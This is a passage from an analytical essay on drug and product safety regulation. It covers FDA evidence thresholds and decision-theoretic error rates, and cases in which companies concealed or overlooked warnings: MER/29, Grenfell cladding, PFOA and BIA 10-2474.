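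The FDA's June draft guidance is more cautious than the article. The FDA generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or a single highly persuasive trial. It also ties the error rate to what was known beforehand. If a drug had a low chance of working, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% in a single trial may be too lenient. In some other circumstances, the agency may accept a weaker result. This follows from the same arithmetic as the table above. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to explain why it wants a second trial, whereas companies previously had to explain why they had only one.

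It is not yet clear how the FDA will apply the policy, because the guidance is still a draft and both Makary and Prasad have left. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, retreated from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles (RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*), so the draft is probably a better guide than the article. By December, Sara Brenner had replaced Diamantas as acting commissioner (Tobacco Reporter's *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner* (2026)).

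The bar for rare diseases has also changed with the agency's leadership. In November 2025 Makary and Prasad introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to so few patients that a randomized trial isn't feasible. But they insisted that uniQure run a new trial, with sham surgery for the control group, before they would consider its gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, decided that the existing data were sufficient for a review, and uniQure applied in September 2026 (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*).

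### Choosing an error rate

Decision theory offers a way to set the bar without a fixed convention. Suppose a regulator believes that a drug works with probability p. Let B be the harm to patients if the regulator rejects a drug that works, and H the harm if it approves one that doesn't. Approval is the better choice when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

The worse the disease, the larger B becomes and the less certain the regulator needs to be. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates the severity of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. It adds a disease's deaths to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and divides the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The paper sets the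 harm of a useless drug at 0.07, the equivalent score for the adverse effects of medical treatment. With these figures, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug that has more than a 9% chance of working, but should require 58% for a prostate cancer drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo then looked for the trial that would do the least harm overall. In their model a drug either has a modest benefit or has no benefit and causes side effects, and before the trial both are equally likely. The expected harm is:

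½ × H × (αN + n) + ½ × B × N × (β + γn)

N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial. α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The first half of the formula covers the harm a useless drug does to the n trial patients who take it and, if it is wrongly approved, to everyone with the disease. The second half covers effective drugs, where every extra trial patient delays the drug for everybody. γ is the harm from that delay, set at 0.00004 per patient. A larger trial reduces both kinds of error, but it exposes more people to the drug if it is useless and delays approval if it works.

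The table shows the error rates and trial sizes that minimize this harm for six of the diseases.

| | Severity | Best one-sided error rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

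The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best error rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The number of people with the disease mainly affects the size of the trial, because a mistake would affect more people if the disease is more common. Above about 200,000 patients, the number hardly changes the best error rate, since the harm from both kinds of mistake grows in proportion.

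The general conclusion that one error rate cannot suit every disease is hard to dispute, but the specific rates are much less certain. They depend on the assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would give a best error rate of about 4% for pancreatic cancer instead of 28%. The model also uses a single figure for side effects, although cancer drugs can be far more toxic than the average treatment.

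A lenient bar would also change which drugs companies submit. Suppose an approved drug earns $1 billion. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of approval, a company that tests one can expect to earn $25 million on average, which is less than the cheapest pivotal trial costs by Prasad and Makary's estimate. If the chance is 28%, the company can expect $280 million, which is more than the most expensive trial costs. Companies would then have a reason to test drugs they doubted would work, so a smaller share of the tested drugs would be effective.

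### When to stop waiting for evidence

A regulator can also delay its decision and ask for more data. In 2004, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, modelled drug approval as a decision about when to stop waiting, and Carpenter and Ezell draw on that work in their account of approval regulation. The regulator starts with an uncertain estimate of how dangerous the drug is and revises it as evidence arrives. Later results usually change the estimate less than early ones. Meanwhile, patients go without the drug, and their advocates, the press and the company complain. Review deadlines and industry fees add to the pressure. The regulator approves the drug once it expects to gain less from further evidence than it loses by waiting.

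Approval is hard to reverse, since withdrawing a drug means publicly admitting a mistake. In Carpenter's account, the regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping dangerous products off the market, so a false approval harms it more than a false rejection.

How heavily a regulator weighs deaths from approved drugs against deaths from delay can change its decision. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would save 100 lives a month. If it is dangerous, it will kill 2,000 people before anyone notices, but six more months of study would reveal the danger. Waiting would lose 540 lives on average (90% of 600) and save 200 (10% of 2,000), so the regulator should approve the drug now. But if it counts a death from an approved drug three times as heavily as a death from delay, the 200 counts as 600, which is more than 540, and the regulator will wait.

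The model also predicts that the FDA will move faster when patients are well organized, even if the evidence is no better. Carpenter tested this in 2002 on 450 drugs that the agency had reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came sooner for diseases with more press coverage and for those whose richest patient organization had more money. This is consistent with regulators responding to the consequences of delay, but it doesn't show whether they approved the favored drugs too early or the others too late.

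### The costs of delay

Critics argue that the FDA's fear of approving bad drugs leads it to reject good ones, and that people die as a result. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these victims in an "invisible graveyard". The best-known estimate of the damage comes from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which the Cato Institute cites. He projected how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments and found that the actual number was 61% lower. He also concluded that the law had cut good and bad drugs alike, as an arbitrary quota would have. The Cato Institute adds that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s.

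Other causes may have contributed to both figures. Peltzman's figure depends on his projection, and introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain in the 1960s, before it required proof of effectiveness. The fall there was smaller, so the amendments probably explain part of the American decline. Development costs kept rising for forty years after the law changed, and the 1962 requirement alone cannot explain all of that increase.

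How much patients lost also depends on whether the missing drugs would have worked. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 not effective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. When a patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible, a problem that controlled trials solve. The Cato Institute concedes this difficulty but still argues that proof of effectiveness adds little, because doctors and patients find out what works by trying it.

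Mistaken approvals can also cause deaths that nobody attributes to them. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats. Deaths caused by the drugs looked like other deaths among heart patients, so the harm went unnoticed until researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in these patients. In that trial, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

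### What a clean safety record rules out

Trials large enough to show that a drug works may still miss rare harms. If a harm strikes each patient independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

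When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to any series of independent trials, including tests of an AI model. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Among two million users, that would mean 2,000 cases. Chloramphenicol caused a fatal blood disease in 1 in 20,000 patients. To bring the limit down to that rate, a company would need 60,000 patients with no cases.

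The rule gives the strongest assurance of safety that a trial with no observed harm can provide. It assumes that trial patients resemble later users, that they take the drug for as long, and that doctors recognize the harm. Extra heart attacks caused by a drug are harder to detect because some patients would have had one anyway.

Relying on one trial can also weaken the evidence on safety, because fewer patients are tested. If a company enrols 1,500 patients instead of 3,000 and none of them suffers a particular harm, the upper limit on the estimated rate of that harm doubles to 1 in 500. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA may still require additional trials when it needs more evidence on safety, but they expect this to be the exception.

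### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were pressing for faster access to drugs. The program covers serious conditions for which existing treatments are inadequate. A company can win approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. Since December 2022, the agency has been able to require that this trial be under way before it grants approval.

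The FDA points out that accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence. A company must show convincingly that the drug affects the surrogate, but the link between the surrogate and the patient's health can remain uncertain. Encainide and flecainide, for example, suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths in a trial of heart attack survivors. If researchers have already validated the surrogate as a predictor of benefit, the company can seek traditional approval instead.

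Accelerated approval makes the most sense when a disease is severe, the surrogate is closely tied to the cause of the disease, and the confirmatory trial will finish soon. Until that trial finishes, patients take a drug that may not help them, and some may be unwilling to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two Phase III trials with the same design, each with about 1,600 patients. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Seven months later, with more data, Biogen announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the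 high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer concluded that the two trials together did not show a benefit. In November 2020 the agency asked a committee of outside advisers whether it could reasonably treat the positive trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and the other was uncertain.

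A rough calculation supports the advisers. Giving the high-dose results from both trials equal weight produces a one-sided p-value of about 5%, twice the usual 2.5% threshold but close to the error rate that Montazerhodjat and Lo's model recommends for Alzheimer's. But the model assumes that half of the drugs tested work, and most earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. Biogen had also tested two doses and stopped the trials early, which makes a positive result by chance more likely.

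In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, by a different route called accelerated approval. It did so because the drug clearly removed amyloid, although an official had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Three advisers resigned. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, and the company initially set the price at $56,000 a year. Around a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling visible on scans, mostly without symptoms.

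In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most Americans over 65, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. This decision affected the drug's sales more than any other. A congressional investigation later that year criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen during the review. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so the trial will not show whether the drug works.

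Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it traditional approval in 2023. The result makes amyloid a more credible surrogate than the advisers had reason to think in 2020, but it doesn't show that the FDA judged aducanumab correctly on the evidence it had.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles and almost always affects boys. Patients lack the protein dystrophin, and the therapy uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version called micro-dystrophin. The treatment is a single infusion that costs $3.2 million.

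In an early randomized trial of 41 boys, the treated boys produced the engineered protein, micro-dystrophin, but after 48 weeks their movement scores were not significantly better than those of boys on placebo. The company, Sarepta, applied for accelerated approval with the protein as a surrogate for benefit. FDA reviewers objected that nobody had shown that producing it predicts a benefit. A boy who receives the therapy also develops antibodies to the virus that delivers it, which may prevent him from receiving a better gene therapy later. The agency's outside advisers voted 8 to 6 in favor.

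Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's center for biologics, overruled the reviewers. In June 2023 he approved Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could still walk, an age group that had appeared to do better in the earlier trial. Small subgroups often produce such differences by chance, so the confirmatory trial mattered a great deal. That October, Sarepta reported that the confirmatory trial, which enrolled 125 boys, had missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than the placebo group on a 34-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did do better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up from the floor.

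Marks relied on those measures in June 2024, when he overruled his staff again. He gave Elevidys traditional approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. The severity of Duchenne is a reason to accept weaker evidence, because rejecting an effective drug would do these boys great harm. But severity does not make a drug more likely to work, and the confirmatory trial should have lowered the estimated chance that Elevidys did. The evidence on safety was also thin, particularly for patients who could no longer walk. They tend to be older and heavier, and receive more of the virus because the dose depends on body weight. Even if 50 such patients had taken the drug without a death, a death rate of up to 6% would still have been plausible by the rule of three.

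In March 2025, Sarepta reported that a teenage boy who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it reported a second such death. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, then agreed to pause. A week later the FDA let it resume treating them. That November the agency limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning, about fatal liver injury.

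## Warnings that were hidden from the decision-maker

FDA reviewers had the disappointing trial results when they argued over aducanumab and Elevidys. But a company can keep such results from a regulator, because it usually runs the tests on its own product and writes the reports. The makers of a cholesterol drug, a cladding panel and a chemical used in Teflon all withheld or altered warnings. The British government also had a warning about the cladding and did not pass it on.

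### MER/29

Merrell was already selling triparanol, a cholesterol drug with the trade name MER/29, when it applied to market thalidomide. Men who had taken triparanol sued over cataracts, and two courts reviewed the evidence in 1967. The California Court of Appeal's *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc* gives a harsher account of the company than *Sidney Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.*, decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

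Merrell began testing the drug on animals in 1957. In the first study, which lasted six weeks, every female rat on a high dose died, and all of them had abnormal blood changes. Rats on a lower dose also had abnormal blood changes, as did monkeys in a study that ended in March 1959. The company's director of biological science, Dr. Van Maanen, then told a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to enter false weights on the monkeys' chart, continue the records of some monkeys past the dates of their deaths, and add a monkey that had never been in the study. When she protested, her supervisor, William King, told her to do as Van Maanen said "and be quiet".

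Merrell included the chart in its application to the FDA that July. It also reported that four of eight rats had died in a study that had killed all eight, and it left out the blood changes. The FDA replied that the margin of safety looked low and asked for longer studies in rats and dogs. Merrell's liaison officer assured the agency that the company had seen no blood changes in rats or monkeys.

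The first signs of eye damage appeared in early 1960, while the FDA was still deciding whether to approve the drug. According to the California court, nine out of ten rats in one study developed opacities in their eyes, as did 25 of 36 in another. Merrell reported only that eight of 20 rats had mild inflammation of the eye, and did not mention that a dog had gone blind. The FDA cleared the drug in April.

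The Second Circuit gave reasons to take some of these findings less seriously. The dogs had distemper and hepatitis, and when Merrell repeated the study with healthy dogs, none developed opacities. A consultant had told the company that changes to the cornea were common in laboratory rats. The FDA might have accepted these explanations, but it could not judge them where Merrell had left out the findings.

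Human trials could not have made up for the missing animal results. More than 2,000 patients had taken MER/29 before its release, and their doctors reported no cataracts. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 667. About 400,000 people took the drug in all, and doctors reported 490 cases of cataracts, or roughly 1 in 800. Most users had stopped within three months, and the California court heard evidence that a very high percentage would have developed cataracts if they had continued.

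Two outside laboratories repeated the warning after the drug went on sale. In the summer of 1960 Loretta Fox, a researcher in Florida, told both Merrell and the FDA that her rats had developed eye opacities. The FDA asked Merrell to comment, and King replied that the company had seen eye changes in only one group of animals, on one occasion. By October every rat on the higher dose in his own long-term study was blind. In January 1961 the drug company Merck told Merrell that its rats and dogs had developed cataracts. Merrell didn't pass the finding on to the FDA. It had no specific duty to do so, because FDA rules required it to report only its own results and those of investigators it had supplied with the drug, and Merck had made its own supply.

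In October 1961 the Mayo Clinic reported cataracts in two patients, and dogs in Merrell's repeat of the Merck study developed them too. FDA officials wanted the drug off the market but settled for a strong warning letter to doctors. They also told Merrell to submit all data on side effects as soon as it received them. Merrell maintained that it could decide for itself what to send.

In April 1962, FDA inspectors arrived unannounced at Merrell's laboratories and took the records of its animal experiments. Merrell withdrew the drug that month, telling doctors it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to Time's *Medicine*. The Second Circuit thought the inspection had hastened the withdrawal by a few days at most, because reports of cataracts in patients were already accumulating.

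Prosecutors charged the company on twelve counts of withholding information from the FDA and making false statements to it. It pleaded no contest to eight and paid a fine of $80,000, while MER/29 had brought in $7 million in its first year. Several hundred patients also sued, for potentially far more than the fine. A California jury awarded Allen Toole $175,000 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge halved the punitive damages to $250,000, which the California Court of Appeal upheld. The Second Circuit let Sidney Roginsky keep his $17,500 in compensation but struck out $100,000 in punitive damages. The court found no proof that anyone above Van Maanen knew about the falsified chart, or that the company's officers knew about the cataracts that King had left out of his reports. If that is right, Merrell's staff hid the warning from their own managers as well as from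 the FDA.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, passed six months after the withdrawal, also required companies to keep records and report on drugs already on sale, and gave inspectors wider access to those records. Detailed rules on how laboratories must document animal studies came later, after fraud at contract laboratories. The memory of MER/29 also influenced the labeling of the first statin, lovastatin, which went on sale in 1987. *Statins* (Junod, 2007) explains that the FDA had the label recommend yearly eye examinations, although statins work differently from MER/29. The FDA dropped the recommendation when follow-up found no cataracts.

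### The government's test of cladding like Grenfell's

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Its main fuel was the cladding, whose panels had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin aluminium sheets.

The British government had paid for a test of this kind of panel 16 years earlier. After a survey of the cladding on buildings, it commissioned 14 fire tests from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing body. On 18 July 2001, BRE staff tested polyethylene-cored panels on a 9-metre mock-up of a building. Flames reached 20 metres within five minutes, Inside Housing reports. According to The National (2022), the testers had to stop the test early, and a BRE witness told the public inquiry that the results went to the government to alert it to the problem.

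By September 2002, officials had a large-scale test result showing how dangerous the panels were, but they issued no warning to the industry. Inside Housing describes the danger as one the government knew about for 15 years. Official guidance kept a fire standard, Class 0, that appeared to permit the panels. Class 0 relied on small tests that mainly measured how a product's surface reacted to fire. The panels could do well in these tests because their surface is aluminium, even though the core would burn fiercely once exposed. A designer who followed the guidance therefore had little reason to suspect the panels.

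### Arconic's two tests

Arconic, which made the panels used on Grenfell Tower, had its own warning. It sold the panels as flat sheets under the name Reynobond 55 PE. Specialist firms then either riveted them flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, cut grooves in them and folded them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its Phase 2 report, describes how a French laboratory tested two forms of panel for Arconic, riveted and cassette, on 2 December 2004. The European test exposes a sample to a single burning item and measures, among other things, how fast it releases heat. The riveted panel achieved Class B, a fairly good rating. The laboratory had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because heat release had exceeded 400 kilowatts. According to Inside Housing, the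 cassette burned ten times as quickly as the riveted panel and released seven times as much heat.

The result puzzled Arconic's staff, who had expected a cassette to do better because it has fewer exposed edges. But the grooves expose more of the core, and the folded shape can trap molten polyethylene. Rivets also help hold the aluminium sheets in place, so a panel without them is more likely to warp and open up. Claude Wehrle, who handled the technical side of certification, said the company had regarded the result as a rogue one. It could have repeated the test to check, but it didn't, and it kept telling customers that the product was Class B in either form. Later tests confirmed the result.

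Even the riveted panel's good result was doubtful. In 2016, Wehrle wrote in an internal email that Arconic had got the panel to pass by "arranging" the system. The inquiry could not establish exactly what he meant, but the 2004 test used a 50 mm air gap behind the panel, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm.

To sell the panels for British housing projects, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products. The contract required Arconic to hand over all the test data it had. In May 2007, the BBA's project manager asked for fire data on the standard panel with a polyethylene core. Wehrle sent the riveted result, calling it "the fire reaction certificate for our product", and did not mention the cassette test.

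The BBA could have found the gap from the laboratory's report, which stated that Class B applied only to the riveted form. It also knew that someone would have to cut or fold the sheets before use. But it had agreed to assess the panel as it left the factory, regardless of how builders would attach it. In January 2008 it issued a certificate covering both forms. Six years later Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, which passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

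The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette result, and noted that the company's submissions never suggested otherwise. Wehrle, who lives in France, declined to appear, citing a French law against supplying evidence for foreign proceedings, so the inquiry relied on his written statement and Arconic's documents. Another Arconic witness accepted that without the fire, the result would probably have stayed secret.

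### Celotex and Kingspan

The inquiry also examined the foam insulation makers Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, and Kingspan, which made a small amount. Both used the results of a large-scale British fire test, BS 8414, in which testers build a section of wall and set fire to it. The result applies only to the combination of materials in that wall, so a pass doesn't show that the insulation is safe with any other cladding.

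Celotex tested a wall containing its foam in early 2014, and the wall failed. For a second test that May, the company added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The BRE's test report didn't mention the boards, and the inquiry found that BRE staff had been complicit. Celotex then marketed the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

Kingspan relied on a single test pass from 2005, although the wall in that test was not typical of real buildings. It changed the foam's composition in 2006, and walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan continued to sell the foam for tall buildings based on the 2005 result. That result was genuine, unlike the data Merrell invented, but it misled buyers because it came from an older product.

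After the fire, the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats in England over 18 metres tall. The Building Safety Act 2022 set up a regulator for high-rise buildings and made manufacturers liable for misleading statements about their products when those statements contribute to a home becoming unfit to live in.

### PFOA and the duty to report substantial risks

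PFOA is a synthetic chemical that DuPont began using in 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. No law required anyone to test it first. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let chemicals already in use stay on the market without review. The case shows that when no test is required before sale, the government depends largely on companies to look for harm and report what they find.

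Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty covers information from any source, so it is broader than the rule that let Merrell withhold Merck's findings in dogs. But it doesn't require a company to run tests, so a company that never looks for harm may have nothing to report. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a risk is substantial.

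The EPA did receive some animal data on PFOA and related chemicals. DuPont had submitted results showing that PFOA passed from mother to fetus in laboratory animals. According to a timeline by the campaign group EWG, 3M, which made PFOA and supplied it to DuPont, told the agency in 1998 that a related chemical in its Scotchgard products built up in blood, and sent rat studies showing liver damage.

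The most important result that DuPont withheld was its 1981 finding, from a study of pregnant workers and their children, that PFOA crosses the human placenta. The EPA (2013) explains in its memorandum on the case that it had previously had such evidence only from animals. In 1997, as part of a review of the plant's waste permit, the agency asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied without mentioning the study. The EPA learned of it only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of local residents.

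Bilott's documents also showed that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water in nearby homes exceeded its own PFOA guideline of 1 part per billion. In 2004 he sent the EPA blood test results that DuPont had not submitted, from twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5.

The EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. During the settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, and the agency found three unreported studies from 1997 in them. In each study, rats inhaled a perfluorinated chemical whose identity DuPont kept confidential as a trade secret. The EPA alleged eight violations in all, seven of them under section 8(e), and these three were the only animal studies involved.

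DuPont was prepared to argue that the 1981 study only confirmed the animal data and was not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. This defence is weak because animal results often do not carry over to people, so evidence that this one did should have made the EPA considerably more confident that human fetuses were being exposed. DuPont had a stronger argument in saying that exposure alone does not prove harm, but the law requires companies to report well before they have proof.

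The legal maximum for withholding the 1981 study shows how much the penalty depended on interpretation. The fine could accumulate daily, at $25,000 a day and then, from early 1997, at $27,500:

5,709 days × $25,000 + 1,495 days × $27,500 = $183.8 million

If a judge had decided that the omission did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, the agency's own policy would have divided the penalty by 30, reducing it to $6.1 million. If the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. The EPA also risked recovering nothing for the contaminated water, because the terms of its 1990s amnesty for late reports were too unclear for the judge to understand.

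In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine for all eight alleged violations and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. An EPA official called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. By then, researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of Americans tested. A panel of epidemiologists, set up when the residents settled their lawsuit, later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

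The EPA used information from the settlement when it ordered DuPont to protect drinking water near the plant. A 2017 version of the order required water treatment or another supply for anyone whose water contained more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA (EPA). DuPont's internal guideline had been 14 times higher. In 2016 Congress also required the EPA to start reviewing chemicals already on the market instead of waiting for someone to report a problem.

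### Where the information stopped

The table compares how far each warning got.

| | Who had the warning | Where it stopped | What the decision-maker received | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER/29 | Merrell's toxicology staff | In the reports they wrote up for the FDA, and possibly for their own managers | Falsified and incomplete animal results | Cataracts in patients, then an FDA inspection |
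| 2001 cladding test | The BRE and government officials | With the officials | Builders and designers received no warning | The public inquiry, after the fire |
| Arconic's panels | Arconic and its French test laboratory | Between Arconic and the BBA | The better of two results | Documents obtained by police after the fire |
| Celotex's foam | Celotex and BRE staff | In the test report | A pass, with no mention of the added boards | Investigations after the fire |
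| Kingspan's foam | Kingspan | Between Kingspan and its buyers | A pass for an older version of the foam | The public inquiry |
| PFOA | DuPont | Inside DuPont | Animal data without the human study | A lawsuit by local residents |

Only MER/29 needed a regulator's permission before it could go on sale. To hide the cataracts, Merrell had to send the FDA a misleading report, which inspectors could later compare with the laboratory's records. DuPont could withhold its study by doing nothing. No decision about PFOA depended on the result, so nobody at the EPA had reason to notice that it was missing.

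Concealment makes every clean result less reliable, even those from honest companies. In the first section's example, a test flagged 135 of 1,000 products, 40 of them harmful, and passed 865, 10 of them harmful. Suppose companies hide half of the warnings at random and report those products as clean. The regulator then sees about 932 clean results, and 30 of those products are harmful. The share of clean-looking products that are harmful rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, although the test is as accurate as before. If companies are more likely to hide the worst results, the products falsely reported as clean will also be the most dangerous. Nobody knows what share of warnings companies hide, because the known cases are the ones that ended in injuries, a lawsuit or a fire.

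In several of these cases, the decision-maker had some hint of a problem and asked the company about it. The FDA asked Merrell about Fox's rats, the BBA asked Arconic for fire data on the standard panel, and the EPA asked DuPont what it knew about PFOA's toxicity. Each company withheld the result and gave an incomplete or false answer. The full results emerged only when inspectors, police or a lawyer pursuing a court case obtained the original records.

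## Warnings that were seen but did not stop the release

Sometimes the people in charge of a test or a release see a bad result and go ahead anyway. This may not be reckless, even if it looks that way after an accident, because every large test programme produces odd findings and most of them lead to nothing.

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not told the outcome, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. To judge a decision fairly, an investigator therefore has to consider how a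 finding looked among all the others before anyone knew which one would matter.

### BIA 10-2474: the animal results

In January 2016, a healthy volunteer died and four others developed neurological symptoms after taking BIA 10-2474 in its first human trial, in Rennes, France. The drug, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial hoped to use the drug mainly against nerve pain. Biotrial, a contract research company, ran the trial, which the French medicines agency, ANSM, had authorised. ANSM afterwards appointed twelve outside experts to investigate, and they published their findings in its *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016).

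Bial had tested the drug on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, which is more species than usual. Some dogs on the higher doses lost their coordination, and the toxicologists killed two of them early and reduced the doses for the rest. Many dogs also had damaged lungs. Bial suggested in its toxicology report that they had inhaled the drug. Most of the committee found this implausible because the capsules were designed to withstand stomach acid, but nobody found a better explanation. Five monkeys became so ill on doses between 60 and 250 mg/kg a day that the toxicologists put them down, and another died on 75 mg/kg. Some monkeys on 100 mg/kg had damaged nerve fibres in the medulla, at the base of the brain. Two mice and a rat, also on very high doses, had damage in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

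In hindsight this list looks damning. Brain scans of four of the volunteers showed damage in the hippocampus and the pons, which lies just above the medulla, and in some cases the damage extended further along the brain stem. But the committee warned against reading the animal results this way. Toxicologists deliberately use doses high enough to cause harm, so after almost any accident someone will find animal damage that seems to match. Pathologists examined 40 organs in each animal. If each organ had a 5% chance of looking abnormal at the top dose for reasons unrelated to any danger to people, the chance of at least one such finding would be:

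1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The committee noted that hippocampal damage is fairly common in rodent studies of this kind and that the three animals had behaved normally. Its members looked at the tissue images themselves and agreed that the damage was not alarming. They concluded that nothing in the animal results ruled out giving the drug to people. According to ANSM's *Rennes clinical trial* (2016), they had already reached this view in February after reviewing the studies in which dogs died. A later review, *Beyond Body Weight*, likewise describes the brain toxicity as unique to humans at the doses given.

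CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial*, however, reports that the newspaper Le Figaro obtained an internal ANSM report written just after the accident. According to that report, the agency's reviewer of the animal data had alerted a clinical colleague to effects on the nervous system, including lesions, but the clinical assessment left this out. If that is accurate, at least one specialist thought the findings worth raising before anyone knew the outcome. The committee also conceded that animals had tolerated BIA 10-2474 less well than earlier FAAH inhibitors, which did not seem to have caused such brain damage. That comparison makes the lesions more informative than their frequency in rodents suggests. But companies keep much of this data confidential, and the committee called for a debate on opening it up.

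A test result can be too weak to justify forbidding a trial and still matter to the people who take part. Stéphane Schubhan, one of the injured volunteers, said he would not have risked his life for €1,900 if he had known about the results in dogs.

### From 0.25 mg to 50 mg

The trial started cautiously. The lowest no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) from the three-month studies was 10 mg/kg a day, in rats. That converts to about 97 mg for a person weighing 60 kg, close to the committee's figure of 96 mg. With the usual tenfold safety factor, the first volunteers could have taken almost 10 mg. They took 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of the converted NOAEL.

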